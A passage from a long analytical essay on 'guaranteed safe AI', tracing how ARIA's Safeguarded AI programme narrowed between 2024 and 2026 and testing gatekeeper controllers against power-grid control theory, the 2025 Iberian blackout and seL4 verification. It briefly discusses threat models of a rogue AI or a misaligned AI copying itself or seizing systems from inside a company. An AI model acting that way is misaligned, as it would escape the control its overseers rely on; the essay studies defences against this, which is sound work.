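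### Whether the same people changed their claims

Omohundro is the best person to test this on, because he co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers and later defended them in public. He has not changed his mind about the importance of proof. In his 2025 comment, he maintained that a complex system with no formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods. He also still has the long-term goal of building infrastructure that no AI can subvert.

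Omohundro's account of the DNA example changed. In the 2023 scenario, the software that designed the virus had to prove its output safe for humans. The 2024 paper, as Dickson noted, discussed keeping the risk of harmful applications below a conservative bound for any particular sequence. Both require somebody to work out what a sequence does, whereas an approved list does not. The literature of those years also mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is closer to what Omohundro later described. He therefore did not invent the easier version after the fact, but he did drop the harder one, which his critics had reasonable grounds for thinking he had proposed.

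The 2024 paper is more flexible about the method than Tegmark and Omohundro were, but it still argues that verifiable, quantitative guarantees are necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro had called their plan the only path to safe, controlled AGI. In the thread under *Provably Safe AI*, a co-author of the 2024 paper answered Hatfield-Dodds by quoting its statement that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route". Quoted alone, this looks like another retreat, but the full sentence allows for other routes to those guarantees, such as extracting an understandable policy from a trained network.

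It is harder to accuse Ammann of changing her mind, because she did not write the 2023 paper and said that her reply did not represent everyone who had signed the 2024 one. She did say much more plainly than that paper which problems the method does not suit. Critics can fairly call that a concession by the field, though it is odd to hold it against Ammann, who made it openly.

### Whether security work counts as AI safety

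Ammann denied that guaranteed safe AI is a "full or general panacea to AI risk", but she described it as a promising way to solve problems that are likely critical to humanity's survival. She argued that secure infrastructure makes it harder for a rogue person or AI to cause havoc, and so preserves society's ability to steer through the arrival of more powerful systems. She also thought, in early 2025, that the leading AI companies had no concrete plans for the capabilities she was targeting, beyond working something out in time or voluntarily pausing. A partial solution looks better when the alternative is no plan, so this part of her case weakens as other safety methods improve.

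Several commenters went further and argued that computer security and AI safety are inseparable. One imagined a company building an AI that follows its makers' intentions fairly well and is powerful enough to help them slow the worldwide race to superintelligence. A hostile government that stole a copy could use it to defeat the plan. The commenter thought the top companies were nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Another commenter observed that the argument does not depend on believing that superintelligence would kill everyone or that a pause is desirable.

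This is a good argument for security, but it assumes the AI already does roughly what its makers want. If the AI has other goals, the main danger is the AI itself, and keeping thieves out doesn't remove it. Security could still make it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere or seize other systems, but defending against an insider with legitimate access to many of the company's computers is harder than preventing theft. In both cases, security adds to the value of alignment and control work but doesn't replace it.

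Since Hatfield-Dodds accepts that security can be part of a safety agenda, the remaining dispute is partly about a label. The label matters to a fund choosing between projects. The fund should ask how much AI risk a project removes for its cost, whether or not the project would also stop ordinary criminals. Verified software could do well on that test, but this would not show that anyone can write a safety specification for a general-purpose AI, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds on that point.

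He also complained that the whole approach was "vaporware" and said he would rather see a demonstration than read more papers. A commenter replied that less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper, that ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests, and that no researcher the commenter knew of had promised significant results in 2024. Several had deliberately chosen conceptual work while they waited for better AI tools. That was a fair answer in early 2025, but it could remain so only for a limited time. One of the 2024 paper's co-authors had bet Hatfield-Dodds $1,000 on a provably unpickable lock. He later put his chance of success below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had.

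## How the claims narrowed between 2023 and 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a better test of whether advocates retreated than statements by different people in different years, because its directors had to back their claims with money and explain each change of plan. At £59 million, it is the largest funded programme of its kind, and it runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple wrote its first thesis in 2024, ARIA changed course in November 2025, and Ammann published a second thesis in May 2026.

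### What the narrow demonstration was for

In the original plan, Dalrymple already promised a proof of concept in "at least one narrow domain", such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or allocating radio signals in a 5G phone network. He required a domain that scientists understood and could measure, and in which small differences in the starting state would not make predictions unreliable. Ammann's 2025 restrictions were much the same, so she did not invent them to answer critics.

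But Dalrymple wanted the demonstration to show that the gatekeeper workflow could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. He hoped this would persuade scientists around the world that people could confine the most advanced AI to systems with quantitative guarantees and still get more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. In less than 15 years, those systems would build enough defences against rogue AI to make it safe to release superhuman agents. Rival developers and governments could then agree to follow this path.

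An appendix models that agreement as a game. Two players are racing to build advanced AI, and each chooses a safe design or a mainstream one. Dalrymple assumed a 50% chance of a catastrophic accident with the mainstream design and 0.6% with the safe one. A player who chooses safety alone wins the race only 5% of the time. An accident is worth 0, and winning with a mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 1. If the safe path takes ten years and earns about 17% of mainstream returns in the meantime, the expected payoffs are:

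| A player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but go hungry if they try it alone. If p is the chance that the rival chooses safety, a player should choose safety only when 0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds about 57%.

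A good demonstration on a power grid was meant to reduce the risk from general-purpose AI by convincing each player that the safe path was short and profitable, and that others would see it the same way. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple estimated that people expected the path to take 30 years and earn 3% of mainstream returns, which would make cooperation pointless. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. Those figures are just enough to make the game a stag hunt, but with his other assumptions unchanged, each player would need to be well over 80% sure that the other would cooperate.

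The agreement also depended on how dangerous the players thought mainstream AI was. With the payoffs above, players who put the chance of an accident below about one in three would prefer the mainstream design even if their rival chose the safe one. Dalrymple's sensitivity analysis, which used a lower discount rate, showed the agreement breaking down in a similar way as the assumed danger fell. So the plan needed both a working grid controller and widespread alarm about AI, which the controller would not create.

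### What ARIA cancelled

The 2024 programme had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation. The organisation would adapt frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) to carry out the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple wanted this work done under tight security because he thought the results could also help people misuse AI. In April 2025, ARIA (2025) still described the aim as a "general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow". ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, due by 1 October.

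ARIA then stopped the competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected none of the teams. The last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills needed without his help. The £18 million went to the tools instead. That was a large increase, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* funding notice had put the combined budget for the software platform and its user interface at £14.2 million.

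This cancellation is weak evidence of a retreat, because no team had tried the work and failed, and Tegmark and Omohundro had expected from the start that AI would take over the proving. But ARIA also gave up a useful experiment, in which the machine-learning team planned to train a controller for a complex system in simulation and show that it had proven safety limits and still outperformed controllers without them. Better frontier models make such a controller easier to build, but they do not show that it would be competitive.

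The change also made the programme more dependent on the ordinary alignment methods it had set out to improve on. In 2024, Dalrymple wrote that existing safety techniques could not be relied on, even in combination. Two years later, Ammann's list of open questions for the programme included whether alignment methods would keep working as AI advanced, and whether to assume that frontier models would stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Alignment still matters because the AI helps write the model and the specification, and a proof checker cannot be used to establish whether that help is trustworthy.

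A second cancellation, in the first half of 2026, matters more for the dispute over bounded domains. ARIA dropped a planned second phase that would have funded further cyber-physical applications, with the aim of using guaranteed AI in real operations. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) had reported that nine British teams would work on applications. Some studied power grids. Another, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them.

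ARIA gave another reason besides the speed of AI progress. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI, in which customers would use it through a system with guarantees instead of an open-ended chat service. That reduces risk only if people who want to cause harm cannot get equally dangerous AI elsewhere, such as by downloading a model. ARIA wrote that recent progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

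### Broader tools, easier demonstrations and a smaller political goal

In her 2026 thesis, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". She did not explain the second reason there, but the spread of powerful open models may partly explain it, because an agreement is harder to maintain among many developers than between the two players in Dalrymple's game. If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. Faster progress also leaves less time to negotiate.

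The resulting changes do not all point towards a retreat:

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mainly for AI that controls cyber-physical systems | Also for verifying software and hardware, and for auditing scientific models |
| First demonstration | A physical or operational system, such as a grid or supply chain | Security-critical software |
| Route to lower AI risk | Agreement to use frontier AI only with guarantees, plus stronger defences | Stronger defences |

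The tools' intended scope widened. Dalrymple said in the November interview that they would no longer focus narrowly on controlling cyber-physical systems, and would also cover groups of AI agents and more informal kinds of knowledge. He slightly exaggerated the change, because his 2024 list of possible applications already included epidemics, weather and research planning. The substantial addition was verifying ordinary software and hardware.

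The first demonstrations became easier. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall, a program that controls which messages may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages over dedicated wires, but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall could protect a grid without a model of how the grid behaves. Dalrymple chose information technology partly because its feedback loops are much faster, which mattered if AI would change society sooner than he had expected. Ammann still planned to move on to physical systems later, but left open whether ARIA would hold another funding round for applications in 2027.

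The political goal shrank the most. Dalrymple expected stronger defences to reduce the danger from rogue AI "to an acceptable level" while an agreement restrained the most powerful systems. Ammann promised a "step-change" in society's resilience and did not say how much danger would remain. She still hoped working examples would change what experts and governments believe is possible, but she expected this to happen slowly.

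The great advantage of the smaller goal is that it does not require anyone else to cooperate. In Dalrymple's game, a player who was the only one to choose safety did very badly, but a water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected whatever its neighbours or foreign governments do. In her June 2026 letter, Ammann compared the task to the repairs that thousands of teams made before the year 2000 to stop computers from misreading the date. Those teams did not need a treaty, but they also did not have to restrain anyone building a dangerous technology.

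The change of leadership explains little of this. Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in spring 2026, after the first cancellation, and stayed on as an adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presented the handover as routine. The agency's directors usually serve three years, and Dalrymple had served almost three. The programme's page listed Ammann as director in October 2026, but by 2 December it listed no director and gave no reason.

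### A bounded domain of software attacks

On 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack what they built. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. The short cycles let ARIA raise its targets as AI gets better at writing proofs.

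The call's central argument is that "pure cyber" attacks form a bounded domain. ARIA defined these as attacks that work only by sending bits to code running on hardware. These attacks succeed by making the code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the code may do, and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unintended behavior to exploit.

To make the domain bounded, ARIA defined it to exclude tricking employees, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimated that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of today's losses untouched. The benefit could be smaller still if attackers who can no longer break the code switch to tricking staff. ARIA accepted that these other attacks need defence in depth, and it hired attackers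 because specifications and threat models can be incomplete. This position is close to Dougherty's view of proof as one layer among several. Ammann had resisted that description of guaranteed safe AI the year before.

By December, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects, more than it had planned. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme's page gives the projects' aims but does not name the teams. ARIA also kept the call open, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed a second deadline of 31 October for further blue teams.

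### How much of the critics' charge holds up

Dalrymple proposed a narrow demonstration from the start, and The Next Web (2024) reported it that April. ARIA also announced its later changes and gave reasons for them. The record therefore does not support the suspicion that advocates brought in narrow domains only after critics had shown the general plan to be impossible.

Critics are right that the ambition narrowed. In 2024, the guarantees were meant to govern how the world used its most powerful AI. By 2026, they were meant first to protect selected software from AI that other people run without any guarantees. This strengthens Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates use narrow systems to argue that guarantees are feasible and general systems to argue that they are important. Dalrymple's answer in 2024 was that international agreement would connect the two. ARIA no longer expects that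 agreement in time, so anyone who cites the stakes of the 2024 thesis to justify the 2026 programme needs another way to connect them. Ammann connects them through resilience, which is a smaller claim.

The change of plan is much less informative about whether guarantees can work in cyber-physical domains. ARIA cited the pace of AI and the lost prospect of agreement, and did not report that anyone had tried to model a grid or a supply chain and found it impossible. That is the agency's own account, and its preference for faster feedback fits the critics' view that physical systems are slow and difficult to model. But a sensible funder with less time than it had expected would also prefer faster feedback, even if the critics were wrong. The second phase would have directly tested Ammann's claim about grids and supply chains, but ARIA cancelled it before it could produce a result.

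## Power grids and other controlled physical processes

ARIA cancelled the funding phase that would have put guaranteed AI into real operations, so the evidence about power grids must come from control theory, simulations and the inquiry into a real blackout. Control engineers were proving properties of physical processes long before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI. Their method is easiest to understand for a single quantity, such as the voltage at one point on a grid.

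### Keeping a voltage within limits

Engineers often write voltage as a fraction of its intended value, so 1.00 is exactly right. Suppose the voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05. This range is the safe set, the collection of states that the specification allows. Suppose also that a controller acts once per time step, and that the voltage follows a simple rule:

next voltage = v + u + w

Here v is the present voltage, u is the change the controller commands, and w is the disturbance from everything else, such as a cloud passing over a solar farm or a factory starting up. Nobody can predict w, but the engineers believe it never exceeds 0.01 in either direction. If they are right, the model is a sound overapproximation. The proof must hold for every disturbance up to that size.

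An AI that nobody fully understands proposes u. A simple backup controller can move the voltage up or down by as much as 0.02 per step, which is more than any disturbance in the model can. At 1.05, for example, the backup commands −0.02, and the next voltage is at most 1.04. Every voltage in the safe set is therefore recoverable, meaning the backup can keep the system safe from there whatever the disturbance does.

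As with the water tank, the gatekeeper needs to check only one step ahead, because the backup can take over from any safe voltage. It accepts a command if the next voltage will be between 0.95 and 1.05 even with the worst disturbance. At v = 1.03, the command u = +0.015 could lead to 1.055, so the gatekeeper rejects it and hands control to the backup. The command u = +0.01 leads to 1.05 at worst, so the gatekeeper accepts it.

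The recoverable set is often smaller than the safe set, especially when the backup is slow. If the backup takes k steps to start working, the disturbance can push the voltage by 0.01k in the meantime. With a delay of three steps, the backup can guarantee safety only from voltages between 0.98 and 1.02. With a delay of five steps, it can guarantee safety only from 1.00, and with six, it can't guarantee safety from any voltage.

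Suppose the engineers were wrong and w can reach 0.03. At v = 1.03, the gatekeeper still accepts u = +0.01, and the voltage can end at 1.07. The backup then lowers the voltage by 0.02 while the disturbance raises it by 0.03, so the voltage can keep rising, to 1.08 and beyond. The guarantee fails because the proof assumed a smaller limit on w, although each step of the proof was correct.

A runtime monitor can calculate each disturbance after it occurs by subtracting v and u from the new voltage. If it detects a disturbance of 0.03 while the voltage is near 1.00, the operators may have time to bring in more equipment. If the first large disturbance occurs when the voltage is 1.03, the alarm sounds after the voltage has passed the limit.

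### Certificates for larger systems

A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, too many to check by hand, so engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state a score. Every starting state must score at or below some threshold, every unsafe state must score above it, and no step that the model allows may take the score from at or below the threshold to above it. If such a function exists, the modeled system can never reach an unsafe state.

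For the backup controller in the voltage example, the voltage's distance from 1.00 works as a score, with a threshold of 0.05. While the backup is in charge, this score falls by at least 0.01 per step until the voltage is within 0.02 of its target. Engineers call a score that keeps falling in this way a Lyapunov function, and they use it to prove that the system returns to normal as well as avoiding danger.

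Some disturbances have known probabilities but no firm limit. For systems with such disturbances, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, trained neural networks to act as certificates, using a score that falls on average. If a score can't be negative, starts at 1 and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. So if every unsafe state scores at least 100, the system has at least a 99% chance of staying safe forever. They tested the method on three control tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) extended this work to chains of tasks, where the risks accumulate.

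A certificate has to cover the controller and the physical process together. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, argues that tools that check only the neural network are not enough. A network might always choose a dose within the permitted range and still let the drug build up in the patient's blood.

Size has been the main obstacle, because even splitting the range of each quantity into just two parts gives a system with n quantities 2ⁿ combinations to check. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, found a way to avoid this problem for monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. If danger means that some quantity is too high, they can check a whole block of states by checking its extreme corners, because if the highest corner leads to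 a safe state, every state below it in the block does too.

They used this to certify a model with 13,659 quantities, connected like a large test grid, in about 13 minutes. It took 13,666 queries to a simulator, whereas an older method would have needed at least 2 to the power of 13,659. Despite its size, the model is much simpler than a real grid. Each quantity is the angle of a simplified oscillator, and the model does not include voltage. The certificate concerns whether angles that start below 11.25° stay below 22.5°. It also describes the simulator rather than a real grid, and the method requires knowing beforehand that the system is monotone. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though the larger system may allow behaviour that the original does not, which makes a proof harder to obtain.

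Other recent studies are more realistic in some ways but prove less about safety. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) certifies simple generator controllers on test grids with 39 and 118 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. The certificate bounds how much worse a controller can perform than the best possible one. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) offers a statistical certificate for any controller, however opaque, against the standard danger that losing a single component will overload the remaining lines. The study tested its method on grids of up to 1,354 buses but left testing with a trained AI controller to future work. Ammann's argument needs a learned controller, a realistic model of voltage and a proof of safety together, and none of these studies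 combines all three.

### Backups that nobody has verified

A simplex architecture consists of an advanced controller, a backup and a switch between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. In the original design, engineers had to certify the backup in advance, which is difficult when the physics is complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Ammann recommended their design for AI controllers.

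At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. A second controller, also unverified, extends the command into a complete plan, such as turning left, then braking, then staying still. A trusted decision module uses the model to check whether the plan is safe forever under every allowed disturbance. If it is, the module stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

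The system therefore always has a safe plan, whatever either controller does, as long as it started with one and the decision module works correctly. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledged that a module could achieve this trivially by rejecting every new plan, so they also proved that if the controllers are good enough, a module that accepts every safe plan never overrides the advanced controller.

In one case study, 15 simulated F-16 aircraft each had to cross a circle to the opposite side. When neural networks flew them directly, two collided. With the black-box design, they all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern like traffic on a roundabout.

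A plan that is safe forever has to end in a safe state. A car can stop at the side of the road, a drone can land, and the F-16s can fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. A grid has no comparable state, because switching it off is the harm that the controller is supposed to prevent. The backup therefore has to keep the grid running while demand and the weather change. Engineers could require it to do so for only ten minutes, until human operators or reserve power stations take over, but then the model has to include those operators and stations.

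Grids are easier to guard than self-driving cars in one respect, because a voltage gatekeeper can rely on a meter reading. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that a car's safety guard usually needs AI to recognise other vehicles, which makes the guard itself hard to trust.

### Whether a sound model can be useful

Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor. Dickson noted that about half of all Mars missions had failed, and cited an analysis in which software accounted for roughly 20%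 of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

This is a good reason not to call a machine safe just because its software is verified. It's weaker evidence against Ammann, because the rover's engineers did not use PropCheck on a model of the spacecraft descending through the Martian atmosphere. She proposes to verify models of that kind, which do not have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if 50 degrees is safe.

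The same idea answers much of Dickson's objection that engineers can never measure the starting state completely. Suppose the voltmeter in the earlier example can be wrong by up to 0.005. When it reads 1.03, the gatekeeper allows for a true voltage of 1.035, so it accepts an increase of at most 0.005 instead of 0.01. Poor measurements give the AI less freedom, but the guarantee still holds as long as the engineers are right about the meter's largest error.

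In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that a model could be both sound and precise enough to be useful. The voltage example shows how these aims can conflict. If disturbances can reach 0.03, a model with a limit of 0.01 gives a precise but false guarantee. A model with a limit of 0.03 is sound, but a backup with a strength of 0.02 cannot hold the voltage from any starting point, so the gatekeeper has no safe command to accept.

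Better equipment can solve this problem without better predictions of disturbances. A backup that can move the voltage by 0.04 per step would restore the guarantee, although the AI would have to stay closer to 1.00. Whether a useful sound model exists therefore depends on how the worst disturbance compares with the strength and speed of the available controls. Hatfield-Dodds is too pessimistic about a water tank with a large, fast valve. He may well be right about a national grid, but we can't determine that from general arguments about approximation.

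Finding the worst disturbance is the harder part. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that identifying the properties of a system's environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering it. A long record of safe operation is limited evidence of future safety. If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will last another n hours is about 50%. To establish by testing alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test it for around 115,000 years.

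Engineers can conclude more from the same test when they already have good reasons to trust a design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculated that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, n hours of operation without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. A proof can supply some of that initial confidence, but no more than is justified in the model the proof relies on.

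### What Oxford's grid project has produced

ARIA-funded grid projects include SAGEflex, led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid over the next decade. Small changes in when these devices use power could replace several large power stations, but there are too many of them for a central computer to direct. The researchers therefore train many AI controllers to coordinate with one another instead. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the lack of safety guarantees had kept industry from adopting such methods. The team promised rigorous safety specifications, a set of test problems and a software platform. The project's own page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, adds that the team aims to make the platform work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

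In *GradMAP*, the project's most detailed result, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard 123-bus test network. Each home had a battery, a heat pump or a generator, controlled by its own small neural network with 16 hidden neurons. The neural networks did not communicate, and each received only local information, such as its device's state, the electricity price and the voltage at its own connection. During training, a detailed power-flow model calculated how each device affected voltages across the power network, and the training method penalised voltages that went out of range. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation.

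The permitted range was 0.95 to 1.05. On one test day, controllers trained without the voltage penalty let the voltage reach 1.0862. With the penalty, it peaked at 1.0595. The penalty reduced the worst violation from 0.0362 to 0.0095 and raised the cost of running the devices that day by about 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. Over 31 days not used in training, the method cost about 12% less than a simple baseline that left the batteries idle and ran the generators at full power. Its violations were among the smallest of the methods compared.

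These are good results, but they do not include a safety guarantee. If a controller exceeds the limit on a test day, there can be no valid proof that it never will. The penalty discourages violations during training, whereas a gatekeeper would block them when the controller is in use.

It would also be difficult to add a gatekeeper to this design. The voltage at one home depends on what many other homes do, and each controller has only local information. A separate gatekeeper in each home would have to allow for the worst case in the other 999 homes, and might then have to reject almost every action. The researchers could prove limits on what groups of homes do together, or let the gatekeepers communicate, but either change would lose some of the simplicity that made the method attractive.

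PSAL Oxford lists one other key output, which uses AI to adjust the power drawn by data-centre processors so that they help to stabilise the grid's frequency. It describes this as a demonstration of potential and does not mention a proof. *GridPilot* (2026) tackled a similar problem with a design closer to simplex, in which a simple, deterministic bypass can respond to the grid without waiting for the predictive controllers. In 90 trials on a machine with three processors, the slowest response took 101 milliseconds, well within the 700 milliseconds that Nordic grid operators allow. These measurements do not prove that every response will meet the limit.

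### What a verified controller would have changed in the 2025 blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was the most severe blackout on the European grid in more than 20 years, and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributed the blackout to a combination of causes.

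Most of them involve reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce it and raise the voltage. That morning, operators in Spain and France had to calm oscillations in the grid. Their measures worked but also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within its permitted range.

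At 12:32:57, a generator's transformer tripped and 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second after that. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further without them and more plants disconnected to protect themselves. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

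The simple voltage model could not have represented this cascade because it assumes a fixed limit on the disturbance, whereas in Spain the disturbance grew as the voltage rose. A sound model would have had to include the voltage at which each plant disconnects.

The panel's findings suggest different answers about what a verified controller could have done:

| What the panel found | Would a verified controller have helped? |
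|---|---|
| Operators connected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. | Probably, if it could switch them automatically |
| Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. | Only if the plants let it adjust them |
| Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules called for, and the rules did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes. | Not if its proof assumed an adequate response |
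| Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. | Only if the model included the real settings |
| Spain's upper voltage limit was close to the level at which plants disconnect. | Not if its specification used the official limit |
| Automatic defence plans cut off customers but could not stop the rise in voltage. | Yes, if its specification covered excessive voltage |

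The reactors are the best case for a verified controller because they were a strong backup that was too slow, like the delayed backup in the voltage example. Software can switch equipment faster than people can, and operators might be more willing to allow this if they had proof that it would not make things worse. The controller would have had a difficult job, because operators had disconnected some reactors earlier when the oscillations pushed the voltage too low.

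A controller proven to obey the voltage limit might not have prevented the blackout. Portugal allowed up to 420 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, or 1.05 in the units used earlier, while Spain allowed 435, or nearly 1.09. A controller proven to keep the voltage below 435 kilovolts would have met its specification but left very little room for error.

The defence plans had a similar problem. Cutting off customers is a standard remedy when a grid has too little generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Spain and Portugal's automatic backup activated, but its designers had prepared it for a different kind of emergency. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator also warned that the process for restoring power after a blackout had never had a full test, as González (2026) reported in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica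 for coordination failures*.

Dickson's concern about missing data is stronger here than in the voltmeter example. The panel could only estimate how much generation was lost from units smaller than one megawatt, such as household solar panels, and relied on one inverter company's reports that such units had disconnected. The trade publication Digital Substation noted that there were too few sensors that track rapid changes to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Even an overapproximation needs correct limits, and if investigators could not establish some of these facts in almost a year, a modelling team would probably have struggled to do so in advance.

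Most of the remedies do not depend on formal verification. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as already deployable. One is to let renewable plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. Spain had spent years considering a rule for this. Its secretary of state for energy suggested that some companies may not have wanted the rule approved (Vélez 2026, *El Gobierno atribuye el retraso de la CNMC en la norma clave*). By the end of October 2026, 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity could provide this voltage control, up by 5 gigawatts in three months (Acosta 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*).

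A verified controller added to the Spanish grid in April 2025 would probably not have prevented the blackout, because it would not have controlled many of the plants that mattered, and its proof would probably have assumed that the others followed the rules.

Trying to build such a controller might have been more useful than the controller itself. To write a sound model, a team would have needed to ask how each plant was actually set up, and might have discovered that the reactors were too slow for any proof to be possible. None of the causes involved unknown physics, but this is much easier to see now that the panel has listed them. Before 2025, the team would have had to imagine a kind of blackout that Europe had never had. The blackout is strong evidence that the Spanish grid was not yet a bounded domain, but weaker evidence that engineers could not make it one.

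### A demonstration that could settle the dispute

The easiest test would use real incidents. A team could publish a model of a grid that it believes to be sound, then wait for an incident. If the recorded events fall outside what the model allows, the model was unsound. Otherwise, the team could check whether the model was precise enough to certify a controller. The blackout of 2025 would be a useful first exercise but a poor test, because the team would already know what the model has to include.

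A stronger demonstration would put learned controllers, perhaps Oxford's, behind a gatekeeper on part of a real distribution network for a year. Before it began, the team would publish the safe range, the largest disturbance it expected, and the speed and strength of the backup. A year without trouble would show little by itself, so a separate group would also have to try to produce behavior the model rules out by disconnecting equipment, feeding in faulty measurements and suddenly changing demand, within limits that protect customers. Showing that the network could withstand real attackers would require further tests.

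Hatfield-Dodds would be right about this network if disturbances exceeded the published limit, or if the team had to set the limit so high that the backup controlled the network nearly all the time. Ammann would be right if the limit held and the AI still saved money compared with an ordinary controller, after the cost of the gatekeeper and the extra equipment. The result would be more informative if the team repeated the work on a second network with different owners and equipment, because Ammann's larger argument requires each new domain to be cheap to add, and the cost of the second model would be the first real evidence on whether it is.

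## Verified software and what attackers can still reach

Advocates of provable safety have their strongest case in software. A program's inputs are strings of bits, and its code determines what it does with each of them, so as long as the hardware works as documented, the model needs to include very little of the outside world. To model a power grid, engineers have to estimate how large a disturbance can get. Advocates can also point to a demanding practical test in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional hackers attack aircraft running verified software.

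### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code always follows a formal specification of the kernel's behaviour. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

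The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one defines what each request to the kernel should do, the second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. The team proved that each more detailed version can do nothing that the version before it forbids. Many properties therefore hold for the C code once they are proved for the most abstract description.

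Most of the properties they proved concern invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, if the kernel keeps a list of programs waiting to run, every link in the list must point to a real entry. Checking the code that manages the list is not enough, because any other line that writes to memory might corrupt the list.

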